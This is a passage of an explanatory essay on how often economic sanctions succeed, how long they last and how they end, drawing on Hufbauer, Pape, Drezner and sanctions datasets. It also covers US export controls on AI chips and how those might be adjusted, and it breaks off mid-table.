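# Why failing sanctions persist and what that predicts for AI compute restrictions

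## What sanctions, export controls and compute thresholds are

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance or travel with another country for political reasons. Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technology may leave a country. Governments sometimes keep such measures even when the results fall short of the stated purpose, as they have with Russia. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) recall in *Economic Sanctions* that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave. Most still wanted governments to impose severe sanctions and maintain them. In September 2026, Russia was still fighting and Western sanctions were still in force.

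Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the chips that supply compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. These rules raise the same question of whether the government can and will adjust them if evidence shows they are not working. The answer depends on what "working" means for each measure and who has the power to change it.

### Senders, targets and types of restriction

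The sender is the government or body that imposes a sanction, and the target is the country, firm or person sanctioned. In the Russian case, the United States and the European Union are senders and Russia is the target.

Felbermayr and colleagues use the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Its compilers define a sanction as any measure senders use to restrict economic activity with a target, and they sort the measures into trade, financial, travel, arms and military sanctions. A ban on buying a country's oil is a trade sanction, while a freeze on its bank accounts abroad is a financial one. In 2023, about four in five sanctions regimes contained no trade restriction. The compilers leave out retaliation that World Trade Organization rules permit and unofficial boycotts, such as those that Chinese state media have often started.

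An export control is a rule that bans sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. For example, a US company needs a licence to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to a buyer in Shanghai. Three US departments share the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury administers export restrictions that follow from sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips fall under Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

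A sanction is usually defined by its target and an export control by the item it covers, but governments also use export controls to carry out sanctions, as the United States does against Cuba and Iran. Some writers drop the distinction. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "sanction" for any economic measure that puts political pressure on a target, including tariffs and export controls. The choice of definition affects what we can learn from the statistics. The Global Sanctions Database has no detail on sectors or products, so its averages describe whole sanctions cases and are only indirect evidence about a control on one kind of chip.

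### Coercion, denial and signalling

Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, separates three purposes that senders have for these measures. Coercion means restricting trade or finance to make the target change its behaviour, as when senders pressed Libya to give up its weapons programme in the early 2000s. Denial, which Peez calls constraining, means keeping a capability from the target or weakening that capability, whatever the target decides to do. Signalling means marking conduct as unacceptable, both to the target and to others, as sanctions on apartheid South Africa were meant to do in the 1980s.

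One measure can serve all three purposes and do well on only some of them. The sanctions on Russia have not coerced it into ending the war, but Peez thinks the Russian military is arguably fighting less effectively than it otherwise would, which counts as partial success at denial. He finds it very difficult to gauge whether the sanctions also taught China something about Western resolve over Taiwan. The sanctions have therefore failed at coercion but probably not at denial, so calling them "failing" has no clear meaning without naming the aim.

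Some aims are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a government has withdrawn its troops, but judging denial requires a comparison with what the target would have achieved without the restriction, which nobody can observe. The verdict also depends on how ambitious the aim was. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a body called CoCom to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom and its lessons for controls on China, concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal. The study finds the record less clear if the purpose was to preserve a Western lead in advanced military technology, because the lead lasted and the controls plausibly helped.

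Coercive sanctions and denial measures also end differently. A coercive sanction comes with a demand, so it has a natural end. Researchers call the outcome target compliance if the target met the demand in whole or in part, and sender capitulation if the sender ended the sanction although the target did not. Neither label fits a pure denial measure well, because it makes no demand for the target to meet. It ends when the sender decides that the capability no longer matters, that the target can get it anyway, or that the lost trade costs too much. If a chip control's purpose is denial, the evidence against it would therefore be Chinese firms obtaining or building equivalent chips on a large scale, not China refusing to change its policies.

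Lifting a measure can also damage one aim more than another. In May 2026 the United States issued temporary waivers for purchases of Russian oil to contain the costs of closing the Strait of Hormuz. European allies objected, and Peez writes that the waivers weakened both the denial and signalling purposes of the sanctions.

Officials often cite several aims for one sanction, and Felbermayr and colleagues caution that public statements may hide other motives, such as protecting domestic industry. US export control law also provides for more than one aim. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) lets the government restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, which is denial, and restrict items to further US foreign policy, which leaves room for coercion and signalling. Kilcrease recommends that policymakers write down in advance the conditions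 under which they will judge a campaign to be failing. Otherwise, when a measure misses one aim, its defenders can always switch to another that is harder to check.

### Where a measure sits in law, and who can undo it

The legal form of a measure determines whose consent a change requires.

US presidents impose many sanctions by executive order, usually after declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The same president or a successor can revoke such an order alone. Sanctions written into statute are much harder to remove because only Congress can repeal them, although lawmakers often allow the president to waive parts of them. Congress put the embargo on Cuba into statute in 1996, so no president can end it alone.

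US chip controls are a third kind of measure, regulations, which agencies make. BIS can quickly amend, suspend or withdraw its own rules because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a waiting period before they take effect. A rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 took effect the same day. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended the change for a year from 10 November, about six weeks later. The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that decides what happens to it, however. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its chip rule of November 2026.

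Multilateral measures need agreement among governments. The UN Security Council must pass a new resolution to lift sanctions it imposed without an end date, and any of its five permanent members can veto that resolution. EU member governments must agree unanimously to adopt or renew sanctions, so any one of them can block a renewal. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is looser. Its members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to approve an export.

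Lawmakers and officials can also plan for the end of a measure when they write it. An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes the measure lapse on a set day unless its supporters get it renewed. A review provision obliges the sender to reassess the measure at set times, but the measure stays in force unless somebody acts to end it. A termination requirement ends the measure once a specified condition is met.

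The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls, gives the president broad authority over exports of dual-use goods. Unlike earlier export control laws, it has no expiry date, so Congress never has to vote on renewing that authority. The Act did require a review of licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An expiry date would not guarantee change, however. When the previous law lapsed in 2001, the executive branch kept the controls running by declaring a national emergency and invoking emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The arrangement since 2018 is unusual because BIS can rewrite a chip rule overnight, while Congress has no fixed date on which it must reconsider the agency's power to do so.

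### How the United States controls AI chips

The controls start with a performance limit. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists mostly of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies, so the formula gives more weight to more precise arithmetic. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their TPPs. If it can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP.

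The first half of the formula, 2 × MacTOPS, is normally the speed that manufacturers advertise, so a reader can calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying that speed by the bit length. Some chips run faster on "sparse" data by skipping zeros, but BIS counts only the speed on dense data. Nvidia advertises the H200 at about 1,980 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is about 990 trillion without it. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

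The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips that are powerful for their size, since a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. It applies from a TPP of 1,600 and uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more falls under the same control as one with a TPP above 4,800. For a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier of control covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips for uses outside data centres, such as gaming, are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

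A chip that exceeds the performance limit can still be exported, but the seller needs a licence for certain destinations and customers. Much then depends on how BIS treats the applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers had to meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States. The change loosened the controls substantially without altering the performance limit.

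BIS guidance (2026) confirms that the licence requirement also covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even when the chips go somewhere else. Remote use is harder to control because a Chinese company can rent computing time on chips that it never owns or imports. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), equivalent to about 760 H200s.

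BIS also keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply US products and technology to a company on it, and BIS can refuse, which can in effect bar the company from US supplies. This control depends on who the buyer is, and it can cover goods far less advanced than an AI chip.

These rules would achieve little if they stopped at the US border, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make most advanced chips. BIS therefore uses its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over certain foreign-made goods whose makers used US technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains that US controls also affect what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sell to China because American companies dominate chip design software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. BIS has also used this authority against companies on its Entity List. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers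 and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and foreign factories have since needed a US licence to send these companies the chips made for them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

A training-compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations. If training a model takes more than that number, an AI law places extra duties on the model's developer. The EU and some US states use these thresholds, which apply to the total computation used to train a model, whereas total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can compute.

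## How often sanctions achieve their goals

Estimates of how often sanctions work range from 5 percent to two-thirds. Researchers disagree more about how to count cases than about what happened in them. They differ on how much of an outcome to credit to sanctions, whether to count threats, and how to classify sanctions that have not ended.

### The one-in-three estimate

The best-known estimate, from the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), is that sanctions succeed in about one in three cases. The second edition, from 1990, lists 40 successes among 115 cases that began between 1914 and 1990. The 34 percent that writers usually quote comes from a table that enters five cases twice, which gives 41 successes in 120 entries. The third edition has 174 cases, some of which are split into several observations because they involve several targets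 or goals. Of the 204 observations, 70 were successes, which is again 34 percent.

The authors count a case when a government deliberately withdraws normal trade or finance, or threatens to, in order to change another state's political conduct. They leave out ordinary bargaining over trade and tax, and most export controls meant to block weapons and military supplies. The main exceptions are the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc and China, which the United States and some allies also meant to weaken whole economies.

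Each case gets two marks from 1 to 4. The first is for the policy result: 1 for a failed outcome, 2 for an unclear but possibly positive one, 3 if the sender partly achieved its goals, and 4 if it largely or entirely achieved them. The second is for the contribution of sanctions to that result: 1 for negative, 2 for little or none, 3 for substantial, and 4 for decisive. A case counts as a success if the product of the two marks is 9 or more. Since 4 × 2 is 8, a success needs at least a 3 on both.

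The sanctions on South Africa score 12, the product of a 4 for the outcome, because apartheid ended, and a 3 for the sanctions' contribution, which the authors judge to be substantial. Haiti also gets a 4 for the outcome, because General Raul Cédras lost power. But the sanctions had driven desperate migrants to flee towards the United States, and the authors mark their contribution as negative, which earns a 1. The total score is therefore 4, and Haiti counts as a failure of sanctions although the senders got what they wanted.

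The scoring is therefore stricter than a plain tally of outcomes. Senders at least partly got their way in 54 percent of the observations, so in about a fifth of all observations they did so mostly for reasons other than sanctions. The scoring is lenient in another respect, because a goal half achieved with some real help from sanctions counts as much as a complete victory. Hufbauer and colleagues relied heavily on earlier scholars' verdicts on each case, and they acknowledge that the assessments involve a good deal of subjective judgement. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) points out that both sceptics and optimists cite the study in support of their views.

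### Pape's recoding of the same cases

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five. He was testing whether sanctions alone can change a state's political behaviour. He credited them only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. By his account, 18 of the other 35 cases were decided by force, eight produced no meaningful concession, six were commercial disputes, and three were impossible to call.

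One of the 18 is Greece in 1925. Greek troops had crossed into Bulgaria after a shooting at a frontier post. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, discussed sanctions on 26 and 27 October but chose a naval demonstration off the port of Piraeus instead. Greece agreed to withdraw on 28 October. Hufbauer and colleagues include threats in their definition of sanctions, so the discussion might qualify, but a measure the League rejected probably contributed little to the result.

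Rhodesia matters more, because people on both sides of the debate have used it. Britain banned nearly all trade in 1965, after the white minority government declared independence, and the UN followed with sanctions. The government gave up power in December 1979. The 1990 edition counts this as a success and puts the cost at 13 percent of Rhodesia's gross national product (GNP). Pape points out that the economy shrank by 5 percent in the first year and then grew by almost 8 percent a year from 1967 to 1974. The war then escalated. Guerrilla forces grew from fewer than 100 fighters in the early 1970s to 50,000 by late 1979, with Soviet and Chinese aid and bases in Mozambique, and the government had to call up as much as half of the white workforce. On this evidence, force looks like the main reason the government gave up power, though sanctions may have made the war harder to pay for.

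Pape's account of Suez is less convincing. Britain and France invaded Egypt on 5 November 1956 and accepted a ceasefire the next day. The usual explanation is American financial pressure on the pound. Pape attributes the retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat, and he has some good evidence. Harold Macmillan, Britain's finance minister, later claimed to have told the cabinet that the country had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week, but Treasury records put the loss at $85 million. The next day Prime Minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Eisenhower about the danger of Soviet intervention and did not mention economic pressure. But Eden was writing to the head of the government applying that pressure, so his silence about it proves little. Pape also reports that Eden told his French counterpart he could not go on without the United States, which suggests that American disapproval mattered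 too.

The five successes that Pape accepts are small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s, and Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. El Salvador kept three murderers in prison in 1987. The most substantial concession came from Nepal, which agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border in 1989, though the domestic revolt against Nepal's king was a more important event.

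Five successes in 115 cases is just over 4 percent, the source of the "about 5 percent" figure. Pape also removed 30 entries that he thought were not sanctions cases, such as wartime blockades and trade disputes. That leaves 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent, and counting the three undecided cases as successes raises the rate to 9 percent. But he reassessed the 40 claimed successes without giving a comparable review to the cases that the original study scored as failures. This kind of recoding can lower the success rate but can hardly raise it.

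Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that Pape had misunderstood the study's purpose. She wrote that it was meant to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcome a sender wanted, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

Elliott's distinction accounts for much of the gap. The 34 percent figure is the share of cases in which senders at least partly got what they wanted with real help from sanctions, whatever else they were doing. The 5 percent figure is the share in which sanctions succeeded without force or some other stronger cause. The original team, Hufbauer and colleagues, has since conceded part of Pape's point, writing that in many cases sanctions were a necessary component of a campaign that relied mainly on military force. They found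 only nine successes against targets with which the sender was already on hostile terms, and seven of those involved force or the threat of it. Four of the seven come from the Second World War, which they count once for each of two goals against Germany and two against Japan.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments actually imposed. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that this leaves out most of the successes.

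In his argument, the sender first makes a demand and threatens sanctions. The target can yield or stand firm. If it stands firm, the sender can back down or carry out the threat. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so a target that would rather yield than live under sanctions does best to yield before they start. A sender that would rather tolerate the target's conduct than lose that trade does best not to threaten sanctions. If both sides knew each other's preferences and could agree on any compromise between their positions, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions.

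Game theorists give two main reasons why governments impose sanctions instead of settling at the threat stage. First, the sender cannot tell how determined the target is, and the target has an incentive to look determined. Second, some demands cannot be split, and rivals who expect further conflict fear that conceding now will weaken them later. Drezner notes that the models he reviews, including one by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers, all predict that targets inclined to yield will mostly do so when threatened, and that the sanctions governments impose will mostly fall on targets not inclined to yield.

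Threats in security disputes are hard to study because both governments often prefer to keep them quiet. Drezner therefore studied disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where US law makes the threat a formal, public step. Earlier researchers had already recorded whether the target made a significant concession, counting promises only if the target carried them out.

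| US demand concerned | Success when the dispute ended at the threat | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Of the 195 disputes, 69 percent ended without sanctions. Counting only the 60 imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 59 percent for all 195 disputes. The difference in success rate between threats and imposed sanctions is statistically strong for the three groups together, but for trade barriers alone it narrowly misses significance even on a lenient test.

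By contrast, Drezner finds that only five of the 116 cases he counts in the 1990 Hufbauer data ended at the threat stage. The original study scored four of those five as complete successes. Pape still counts two of them, South Korea and El Salvador, among the five successes left after his recoding, so threats account for a good part of the total even in the most sceptical count.

The 67 percent figure warrants some caution. Tuna nets and import quotas are easier to concede than territory, and Pape would exclude the trade disputes. Drezner answers that higher stakes would lower the success rate of both threats and sanctions without removing the gap between them. That is plausible, but his data contain no security disputes, so they cannot test it. He also concedes that selection may run the other way, because governments sometimes consider sanctions, expect them to fail and never make the threat.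 Morgan and co-authors later built a database of both threatened and imposed sanctions, which lets researchers examine both stages across a much wider range of disputes.

If the argument is even roughly right, the sanctions in force at any moment are a poor sample of economic pressure in general, because they fall mostly on targets that have already refused a demand once. The model does not cover measures whose only aim is denial.

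### How the Global Sanctions Database counts outcomes

The Global Sanctions Database has many more cases than the Hufbauer study and treats unfinished ones differently. It records whether each sanction ended in total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement or failure, or is still in force. Any success rate depends heavily on how it counts the sanctions still in force.

Take the 455 cases that concern human rights. Roughly 40 percent are still in force, 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent ended in a settlement and 15 percent ended in failure. In round numbers:

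| Outcome | Share of all cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | 40% | 182 |
| Total or partial success | 40% | 182 |
| Settlement | 5% | 23 |
| Failure | 15% | 68 |

The 182 successes are 40 percent of all 455 cases and about 67 percent of the 273 cases that have ended. The success rate for all 455 cases will be 40 percent if none of the 182 unfinished cases succeeds, and about 67 percent if they succeed as often as the cases that have ended.

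The second assumption is probably too hopeful. Sanctions that succeed tend to do so fairly early, so the longer a case has run, the less likely it is to succeed. In the Hufbauer data, successes lasted about four years on average and failures about eight. Some of the unfinished cases are recent and may yet succeed, but others have run for a long time without success. The eventual success rate for these 455 cases therefore most likely lies between 40 and 67 percent, and the figures alone are not enough to narrow that range.

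The newer database lists a sanction that has failed for decades as "still in force," not as a failure, for as long as the sender keeps it. Hufbauer and colleagues, by contrast, score the US embargo on Cuba as a failure even though it has never ended. Anyone using the newer database to study failing sanctions has to remember that many of them are in the "still in force" group, which looks neutral.

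Another weakness of the database is that its outcomes come from the senders' own statements, and governments have reasons to understate their aims and overstate their results. The political scientist David Baldwin gives a military example in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*. When President Clinton threatened to attack Iraq in February 1998, he described a goal so limited that he could easily declare it achieved, though most observers understood that he wanted more. A database that took the stated goal at face value would record a success. Baldwin thinks scholars should judge a policy by its real goals, which is sound advice but difficult to follow for 1,547 cases. Hufbauer and colleagues also start from officials' public statements when they identify a goal, but they then check these against the work of journalists and historians, which is feasible with fewer than 200 cases.

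### Success by type of goal

Success rates also vary with the sender's goal. The two most recent editions of the Hufbauer study divide goals into five groups. The totals are the same in both editions, but the breakdown by group differs.

| Goal | 1990 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Destabilisation or regime change | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
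| Stopping a limited military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Weakening military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| All goals | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

Some sanctions seek only a modest change, such as the release of a few prisoners. In 1994 Greece blocked European Union aid to Albania and got the jail terms of several ethnic Greek leaders shortened. As one might expect, modest demands did best in the 2007 figures, where half succeeded, compared with about 30 percent of other demands. In the 1990 edition, however, they did no better than average, and attempts to destabilise governments did best.

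The change comes partly from new cases and partly from reclassification. The later edition's regime-change group also includes campaigns for elections and democracy, many of them in Africa in the 1990s, and few of these worked. Pape's findings suggest that the earlier 52 percent largely reflected coups. He found that the United States had sponsored the overthrow of the government in Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile, and the 1990 edition lists all five cases as successful sanctions.

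In the 2007 edition, only four of the 19 attempts to halt a limited military adventure succeeded, none of them after the 1960s. Success also varied with the countries' relationship: sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of observations when sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33 percent when relations were neutral and 19 percent when they were hostile. A friendly target has more trade and goodwill to lose, and less reason to fear that giving way once will invite further demands.

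These simple comparisons don't separate the effects of goals, relations and costs. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore also ran regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. They used three measures of success: the policy result alone, the contribution of sanctions alone, and the combined score. A modest goal multiplied the odds of a high combined score by about four but had no clear effect on the policy result alone. Other things equal, senders with modest goals were not noticeably more likely to get what they wanted, but the coders were more likely to credit sanctions when they did.

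Other findings are just as sensitive. Democratic targets seem more likely to give way on all three definitions, but two of those three results lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for the target's region. Even the fullest model explains less than a quarter of the difference between successes and failures. Drury (1998) reanalysed the 1990 data in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, using a method that ranks degrees of success, and concluded that problems in the original analysis significantly affect its advice to policymakers. The original team tried such methods on its newer data but returned to a yes-or-no measure, because the data often violated an assumption the ranked method requires. Navin Bapat and co-authors also found that results change with the choice of statistical model. The overall success rate is therefore more reliable than any claim about which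 sanctions will work.

### Economic damage and political change

It is much easier to show that sanctions hurt a target's economy than that they achieve their goals. Trade and income figures exist for most targets, and researchers can compare them with earlier years or with similar countries. The losses are sometimes very large. By Pape's account, the UN sanctions that began in 1990 cut Iraq's GNP by 48 percent for more than five years, but the government did not give in.

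The two main studies give different answers on whether economic damage brings concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues find that successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of GNP on average and failed ones 1.6 percent, excluding Iraq, whose losses are far outside the normal range. Cost to the target is their most dependable predictor of success. In their main regression, each extra percentage point of GNP lost raises the odds of success by about a fifth, and the effect appears under all three definitions of success.

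Pape found no significant relationship between a target's economic losses and the success of sanctions. Of the eight cases with the heaviest losses, from Nepal at 4.6 percent of GNP to Biafra, the breakaway region of Nigeria, at 15.2 percent, only Nepal was a clear success. But his recoding leaves so few successes among 85 cases that a regression has little power to detect a relationship. Iran in 1951, Rhodesia in 1965 and Suriname in 1982 all suffered heavy losses, and the 1990 edition scored all three as successes while Pape scored them as failures of sanctions. That change weakens the measured link between economic loss and success.

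Pape gives several reasons why economic damage may not lead to political change. Governments find substitutes and new suppliers, and they can blame hardship on foreigners. They can also pass the cost on to people without power, as in Rhodesia, where the incomes of black people fell while the white standard of living rose. In each case, sanctions would appear to be "working" in the economic statistics while the policy stayed the same.

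It is harder still to tell whether sanctions caused a policy change, because that also requires estimating what would have happened without them. The dispute over Suez depends on a few days of telephone calls and telegrams, even though historians have far better records of it than of most sanctions. So even solid evidence that a sanction has shrunk a target's trade or output does little to show whether the target will do what the sender wants.

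### What range the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that sanctions imposed for political purposes succeed between about a quarter and two-fifths of the time, if success means that the sender got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions made a real contribution. The low end is the Hufbauer rate for sanctions imposed after 1973, which Drezner reports as 24 percent. The high end is the 40 percent of human-rights cases that the Global Sanctions Database records as total or partial successes, based on the senders' own statements. If success means that sanctions alone brought about the concession, the rate is probably below 10 percent. Figures near two-thirds cover either threats over economic and regulatory matters or only cases that have already ended.

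Sanctions can be a reasonable choice even when they are less likely to succeed than the alternatives, if they cost little enough or every alternative is worse overall. Baldwin compares them with war, citing estimates that states that start wars succeed between 40 and 72 percent of the time, usually at far greater cost. He also counts the harm a target suffers by refusing to comply as a partial success. Pape rejects this because it would make failure impossible by definition.

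The range covers sanctions meant to coerce a government, and it is a poor guide to those meant to deny it goods. Pape leaves embargoes on strategic goods out of his count. The closest category in the Hufbauer study, attempts to weaken a country's military potential, has nine successes in 29 observations. That category combines both world wars and the Cold War embargoes with campaigns against nuclear programmes, and the study generally does not score narrower export controls. So none of these counts gives a usable base rate for controls on AI chips.

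## How long sanctions last and how they end

Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), who maintain the largest collection of sanctions cases, write in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, their paper on its fourth release, that "once sanctions are imposed, they are seldom lifted." They infer this from the number of sanctions in force, which rose by 31 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. In those years, senders lifted very few older sanctions and imposed new ones at a record rate.

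About 600 of the 1,547 cases in the same database were in force in 2023, so roughly three in five had ended. The number in force grows whenever senders impose sanctions faster than they lift them. This can happen even if every sanction lasts only a few years, so growth alone does not show that senders seldom lift sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, had written weeks earlier that senders often lift sanctions, whereas governments seldom revoke free trade agreements.

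### Most sanctions have ended

Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel of the German Institute for Global and Area Studies built a dataset to study how sanctions end. Their 2023 paper, *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, covers all 399 sanctions that the United States, the European Union, the UN and regional organisations had in force in 1990 or imposed between then and 2018. They worked from official documents, whereas earlier datasets relied on media reports. By 2018 senders had lifted more than 73 percent of the 399.

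An earlier version gave a higher figure. The GIGA policy paper *Easier In Than Out* (2019) reported that senders had lifted about 85 percent of 292 cases by 2018. That version left out sanctions imposed after 2015, so nearly every sanction in it had about three years or more to end. The later version includes sanctions from 2016 to 2018, many of which had only just begun.

The cut-off date may not explain the whole gap. The later version has 107 more cases, more than nine years' worth of new sanctions at the earlier version's pace, so the compilers probably also added older cases or divided some differently. In either version, the share of sanctions that had ended depends on how long the researchers waited before counting.

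Another test comes from *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Caetano, Galego and Caleiro, 2023), which used 539 sanctions from an earlier release of the Global Sanctions Database, all of which began between 1994 and 2018. By 2018, 362 of them, or 67 percent, had ended. The share was 79 percent for the EU (42 of 53), 63 percent for the UN (30 of 48) and 57 percent for the United States acting alone (87 of 152).

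*How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) uses "termination" to mean that one sender has removed all its measures against a target, even if other senders keep theirs. More than 50 of the 109 countries in the 2019 data faced several senders at once, and those senders lifted their sanctions in the same year in less than a third of cases. Between 2010 and 2014, the EU gradually shortened its list of sanctioned Zimbabwean officials and companies while US sanctions continued. Senders also sometimes reimpose sanctions they have lifted, as the EU did with Fiji and Togo and the United States did with Iran.

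Official records can cause the opposite error by making sanctions look more durable than they are in practice. The EU's 1989 arms embargo on China still counts as in force, although it has practically no effect on EU arms sales there. The UN stopped applying its measures against Libya years before formally lifting them in 2003.

### Many end without the target giving way

The high rate of lifting includes many sanctions that failed. GIGA found that fewer than half of the 292 sanctions, or fewer than 146, ended with some degree of target compliance. About 248 had ended, so senders must have dropped at least 100 without meaningful concessions. Less than a third of all cases ended in complete compliance, according to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, GIGA's web page for the research project behind the dataset. In the database of threatened and imposed sanctions that Morgan and co-authors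 built, only about 30 percent of imposed sanctions ended with the sender achieving even part of its goal.

Some sanctions end because the sender gives up. The EU suspended development aid to Sudan after Omar al-Bashir's coup in 1989 and resumed it in 2002, although his government was still notorious for violating human rights.

A single decision can also end dozens of sanctions at once. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries to make them formally exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. President Obama lifted sanctions of this kind against 44 countries in his first months in office in 2009. If the dataset counts each country separately, this one reversal could account for up to 44 of the 100 or more sanctions that senders dropped without concessions. Even without those 44, at least 58 of the remaining 204 or so ended sanctions, more than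 a quarter, ended without meaningful concessions.

Caetano and colleagues reach a very different split, classing 76 percent of their 362 ended sanctions as target compliance and only 24 percent as sender capitulation. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since they count total successes, partial successes and negotiated settlements as compliance and only outright failures as capitulation. They also include smaller senders that the GIGA data omit. They take their verdicts on success from the Global Sanctions Database, which relies on the senders' own statements, so the 24 percent is probably too low. Even so, it amounts to about 87 failed sanctions that senders ended.

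### The sanctions that last for decades

In the 2019 GIGA data, US sanctions lasted eight years on average, UN sanctions seven, EU sanctions six and those of regional organisations five. Short sanctions after coups lower the average for regional organisations. The African Union's sanctions on Mauritania, Guinea and Niger between 2005 and 2011 all ended within about two years.

Sanctions vary widely in length around these averages. In the sample of Caetano and colleagues, 70 percent lasted less than six years. Felbermayr and colleagues report that 5.4 percent of sanctions begun in the 1950s, including those on North Korea, still apply, a larger share than for sanctions begun in the 1960s, 1970s or 1980s. US sanctions on Cuba date from the 1960s, and the US government is still adding to them. *Sanctions Update* (2026), by the US law firm Steptoe, describes an executive order of 1 May 2026 that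 aims to isolate the Cuban government financially.

The claim that sanctions seldom end is closest to true of US national emergencies, the legal basis for many US sanctions. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for Congress, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) count 69 emergencies declared under that act by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. By September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the totals were 77 and 46, so the number in force had grown almost as much as the number declared. These emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the first, declared over the Iranian seizure of US embassy staff in 1979, is in its fifth decade. But one emergency can cover many separate orders and blacklisted people, so it may outlast most of its original measures.

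### Why the sanctions in force look so permanent

Most sanctions can be short even when most of those in force at a given time are long. Suppose that senders impose ten new sanctions every year, of which eight last two years and two last 30 years. The table shows the sanctions in force in the thirtieth year.

| | Two-year sanctions | Thirty-year sanctions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each year | 8 | 2 | 10 |
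| Imposed over 30 years | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Ended so far | 224 | 0 | 224 |
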